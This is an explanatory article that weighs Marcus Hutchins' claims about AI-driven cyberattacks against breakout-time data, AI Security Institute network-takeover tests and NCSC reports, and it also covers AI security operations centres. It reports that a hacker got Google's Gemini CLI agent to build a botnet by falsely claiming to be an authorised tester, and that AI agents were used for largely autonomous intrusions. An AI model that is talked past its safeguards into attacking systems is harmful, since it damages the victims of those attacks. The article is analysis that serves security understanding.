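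Hutchins was right that the paper described WannaCry as AI-powered. He called this one of its big claims and placed it in one of the first paragraphs, but it is a single sentence on page 6 of 31. He said WannaCry could not have been AI-powered because "the first generative AI model was released in November 2022". ChatGPT came out that month, but OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier text-generating model, in 2020, and other kinds of generative AI existed before that. The paper itself cites research from 2018 on using one of them, generative adversarial networks, to disguise malware's communications.

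The paper also used the term "AI-powered", which doesn't have to mean generative AI, so the date of the first chatbot could not settle the question. The better argument is that researchers, including Hutchins, have examined WannaCry's code and know how it spreads.

Hutchins wrote on LinkedIn that the paper was part of a growing trend of technology companies disguising marketing as academic research, sometimes in respected journals. The MIT group had released this paper in its own working paper series, not in a journal. Hutchins said on Finch's podcast that the MIT name had nonetheless stopped people from taking it "with a grain of salt", and that executives selling AI security products had needed it to be true.

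## Are attackers moving at "machine speed" because of AI?

Security companies sell AI products partly by warning that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. Hutchins rejected both claims in *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay he published on his blog, MalwareTech, on 3 September 2026. He agrees that attacks are getting faster, but says the trend began before generative AI and that few attackers use the technology. His argument against the products is good, but his account of who uses AI left out some important cases, and newer evidence began to make it outdated within weeks.

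### Automation before AI

Malware was spreading quickly long before ChatGPT. The Morris Worm, which a Cornell student released in 1988, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of computers infected with SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached almost every vulnerable machine. Hutchins says that anyone who puts an empty web server online now will probably see hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day. LLMs are slow by comparison. He writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

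Hutchins acknowledges that worms are not quite what the security companies mean by "machine speed". A ransomware attack on a company usually starts with one compromised computer or account. A person then works through the network by hand, looking for administrator access so that the gang can encrypt everything at once. "Machine speed" usually refers to the prospect of AI taking over this manual work, and we can learn little about that from a worm that repeats one trick.

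Hutchins says the manual part varies so little between networks that attackers could probably automate it with a simple Python script. He believes most have not bothered because they are winning anyway. This is plausible, but he has no data for it. And if effort is all that stops criminals from automating, a ready-made AI agent could remove it.

Hutchins expects criminals to keep buying what they need, such as malware and access to company networks, because he thinks nearly all of it is cheaper and better than what they could build with AI. But people can also sell or give away AI hacking tools.

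Hutchins also thinks people overestimate the threat because rare AI attacks get so much coverage. News sites and security companies talked for weeks about PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware". It turned out to be a research project at a New York university, and nobody had used it in a real attack. Ordinary phishing victims don't make the news. This uneven coverage is a good reason not to use headlines to judge how common AI attacks are, but it doesn't show that they are rare, since an attack in which nobody noticed the AI wouldn't make headlines either.

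### Breakout times

Hutchins takes his main figures from the security company CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report. The report tracks breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised computer to another one or to higher access. CrowdStrike put the average for criminals at 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest it had recorded at 27 seconds. Its graph shows the average falling steadily from 2021 to 2025. The fall began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Hutchins sees little reason to credit AI. CrowdStrike also reported an 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled attackers, but Hutchins thinks it did not make a strong case that AI had shortened breakout times.

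It was up to CrowdStrike to show that AI was making attackers faster. But the graph cannot rule AI out either, because it has less than two years of data from before ChatGPT, and the later part of a trend may have a different cause from the earlier part.

Davi Ottenheimer replied to Hutchins on his own blog, flyingpenguin, that even those two years are too many. GitHub opened a preview of Copilot, an AI programming assistant, in June 2021, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 that November. If the AI period starts then, the graph covers almost no time before it. But the Copilot of 2021 seems unlikely to have helped an intruder move around a network any faster.

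Ottenheimer's more serious complaint is that Hutchins accepts the breakout times as "solid numbers" but rejects the 89% figure, although both come from the same company's data and share its biases. He has a point, since outsiders cannot check either figure. But the 89% figure is harder to produce, because someone has to judge whether each attacker used AI, whereas a breakout time is the gap between two recorded events. The withdrawn MIT paper went wrong in making that kind of judgement.

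Some companies infer from an attack's speed that the attackers used AI. Adam Pennington, who oversees a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods at the research organisation MITRE, told a panel that these companies were seeing intruders move between computers too fast for a person or even a team, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That speed rules out people typing commands, but Hutchins' simple Python script could also produce it without AI.

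### What does an AI break-in cost?

Hutchins had questioned the economics of AI hacking before. In April 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws in popular software, including one in the OpenBSD operating system for less than $20,000 of computing. Red Hot Cyber's *AI and Security* (2026) reports that Hutchins thought the OpenBSD flaw was of a type that usually only crashes a computer, and that the price reflected what Anthropic charges rather than what the computing costs. He also thought that flaws remain undiscovered mainly because people have too little incentive to look for them, and that attackers are more likely to use phishing.

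Later events have weakened Hutchins' point about incentives. In November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, and he credited AI with speeding up this work. But Martin (2026) also notes in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws, which fits what Hutchins said about phishing.

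In the September essay, he used a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute to estimate what it would cost a criminal to have Mythos Preview take over a whole network. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and nobody was defending it.

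The calculation has three steps:

1. The institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Hutchins priced this at $2,500 to $12,500, depending on how much of it was writing, which costs more.
2. Ten attempts would therefore cost $25,000 to $125,000.
3. Dividing by the three successes gives about $8,000 to $42,000 for each network taken over.

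Hutchins wrote that a criminal could easily hire several people for that money. Even the low figure works out to about $400 an hour for a 20-hour job.

The estimate was probably much too high. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Both models are cheaper than Mythos Preview, but Hutchins' lowest price per attempt is 29 times that amount. He seems to have ignored the large discounts that AI companies give when a model rereads the same text, which agents do constantly.

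Ottenheimer objects that criminals could not buy access to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had restricted it to about forty organisations. He would rather price models that anyone can download, and says the company AISLE reproduced a showcase Mythos finding with eight of them, one costing eleven cents per million tokens. But finding a flaw that someone has already found is much easier than taking over a network. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a run with the downloadable model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19, but it didn't get as far as a closed model released seven months earlier.

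OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a better counterexample because it matched Mythos Preview's original 3 out of 10, and anyone could already use it in ChatGPT, as The Decoder points out. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that result and a better one for a newer version of Mythos Preview. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) added results for a harder network.

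| Published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
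| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Hutchins could have used the May results. With six successes instead of three, his own method gives about $4,200 to $20,800 per takeover.

The December results, which Hutchins could not have known about, make his estimate obsolete. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over at a median cost of $168, about 2% of Hutchins' lowest figure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

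His point about undefended networks still applies in part. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team responding to the attack. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version.

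Hutchins wrote that he could find no reliable timings for AI attacks. The December test provides some, and they are slower than "machine speed" implies. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and its median run took 15.4 hours. Those runs took over a whole network, so their times are not comparable with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, which covers only the intruder's first move. But they suggest that AI's main advantage for attackers may be its low price rather than its speed.

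### How many attackers use AI?

Hutchins wrote that most threat actors were not adopting generative AI, "at least not yet", and that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare. He based this largely on more than a decade of studying criminals' servers and software. Ottenheimer replies that nobody can check what Hutchins has seen, the same problem Hutchins complains about in others' claims. A company's head of security cannot weigh his experience against CrowdStrike's.

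Ottenheimer also asks why PromptLock is the only AI attack Hutchins names. Ottenheimer would have included the amateur in the OALABS logs. Hutchins didn't mention HexagonalRodent either, although he had exposed that group's use of AI in April.

The other case on Ottenheimer's list is a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic said that a Chinese state group had used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, with the AI working 80 to 90 percent autonomously. Ottenheimer has doubts because Anthropic detected, attributed and reported the campaign itself, and nobody corroborated its account. Anthropic was well placed to see what Claude did, but outsiders cannot check the percentage or the attribution, and an AI company benefits when its model looks powerful, even when attackers are using it.

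*Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes one of the smaller cases that followed, in which a man told Google's command-line AI agent that he was an authorised security tester. The botnet he created was small, so it matters more as a sign that attackers are adopting AI than as a threat.

Stuart McKenzie of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, sees much wider use of AI by attackers than Hutchins does. *AI Has Changed The Speed And Scale Of Cyberattacks* (Witts, 2026) reports that McKenzie told a London conference in June that "the speed is massive" and that LLMs help criminals find flaws on a greater scale than ever. Witts summarizes the day's message as a claim that attackers have "fully adopted AI" at every stage of an attack. McKenzie cited malware that uses LLMs and one previously unknown flaw that attackers had found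 with AI. These examples show that some attackers use AI but not how many, so they don't establish full adoption. Deception by telephone was still the most reported threat.

The best evidence of a change came after the essay. In late September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

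Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were using AI frameworks designed for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission. Microsoft says a China-aligned group also used Artex, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). Another framework on the NCSC's list, Cairn, features in IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026), about a hacker who reportedly breached more than 100 company websites.

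This weakens Hutchins' argument that criminals follow the path of least resistance and therefore avoid AI. With a free framework and a cheap model, using AI may well be the easier option. He could still be right that most attackers don't use it, since "a marked rise" in AI attacks could still leave them a small share of all attacks. But "extremely rare" is now hard to defend. Hutchins had promised in the MalwareTech essay to be the first to raise the alarm if major AI attacks began.

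The NCSC also said these frameworks work faster than human attackers. The security expert David Kennedy says that an AI-driven attack got past two-factor authentication, stole a company's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes. Such an attack would match the security companies' warnings, but IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) describes the incident as unverified.

### Would an AI SOC help?

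Even if AI attacks become common, Hutchins thinks many companies are buying the wrong protection. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches security alerts and responds to intrusions. Hutchins calls a SOC an "AI SOC" if it uses generative AI agents instead of analysts or cannot function without generative AI. He doesn't object to AI in a supporting role, and says he knows of no SOC provider that doesn't use AI this way.

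Hutchins' main objection is that even if AI assesses alerts instantly, the rest of the response can still be too slow. Someone has to declare an incident, agree on a response and then shut the intruder out, and in many companies the SOC doesn't control that last step. If shutting the intruder out takes 30 minutes, an attacker with the average breakout time of 29 minutes breaks out first.

Faster assessment can still help, even though this shows that it isn't enough. Suppose a company takes an hour to assess an alert and 30 minutes to act on it. Instant assessment would cut the total from 90 minutes to 30, and the company would catch many of the slower intruders. Even if the company responds a minute after an attacker reaches a second computer, the attacker has not yet encrypted the network, so the delay need not be a disaster. Hutchins accepts that any gain in speed hurts attackers, as long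 as accuracy doesn't suffer.

He doubts that it would hold up, because defence is harder for an AI than attack. An attacking agent mostly has to check whether each step worked, while a defending one has to sort through far more data, work out where the intruder is and avoid shutting down something the business needs. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, likewise warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, as Martin reports. Even so, at the conference where Pennington spoke, the security researcher Paul McCarty said many companies had told him they were moving money from existing security tools to AI, which he called "a terrible, terrible policy", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

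Hutchins wants companies to protect stored passwords, give each account only the access it needs and stop most computers from connecting directly to one another. When an alert is almost certainly genuine, ordinary security software should isolate the computer and lock the account automatically. Ottenheimer agrees with all of this despite his objections to the argument. According to Martin, the NCSC said in November that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC added that current AI frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later ones might not be.

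Hutchins has a commercial interest of his own, which he doesn't mention in the essay. His employer, Expel, sells managed detection and response, a monitoring service that competes with AI SOCs. Not all of his advice suits Expel, however, since he also criticises companies that pay for an outside SOC to satisfy their insurers but neglect their own network's security.
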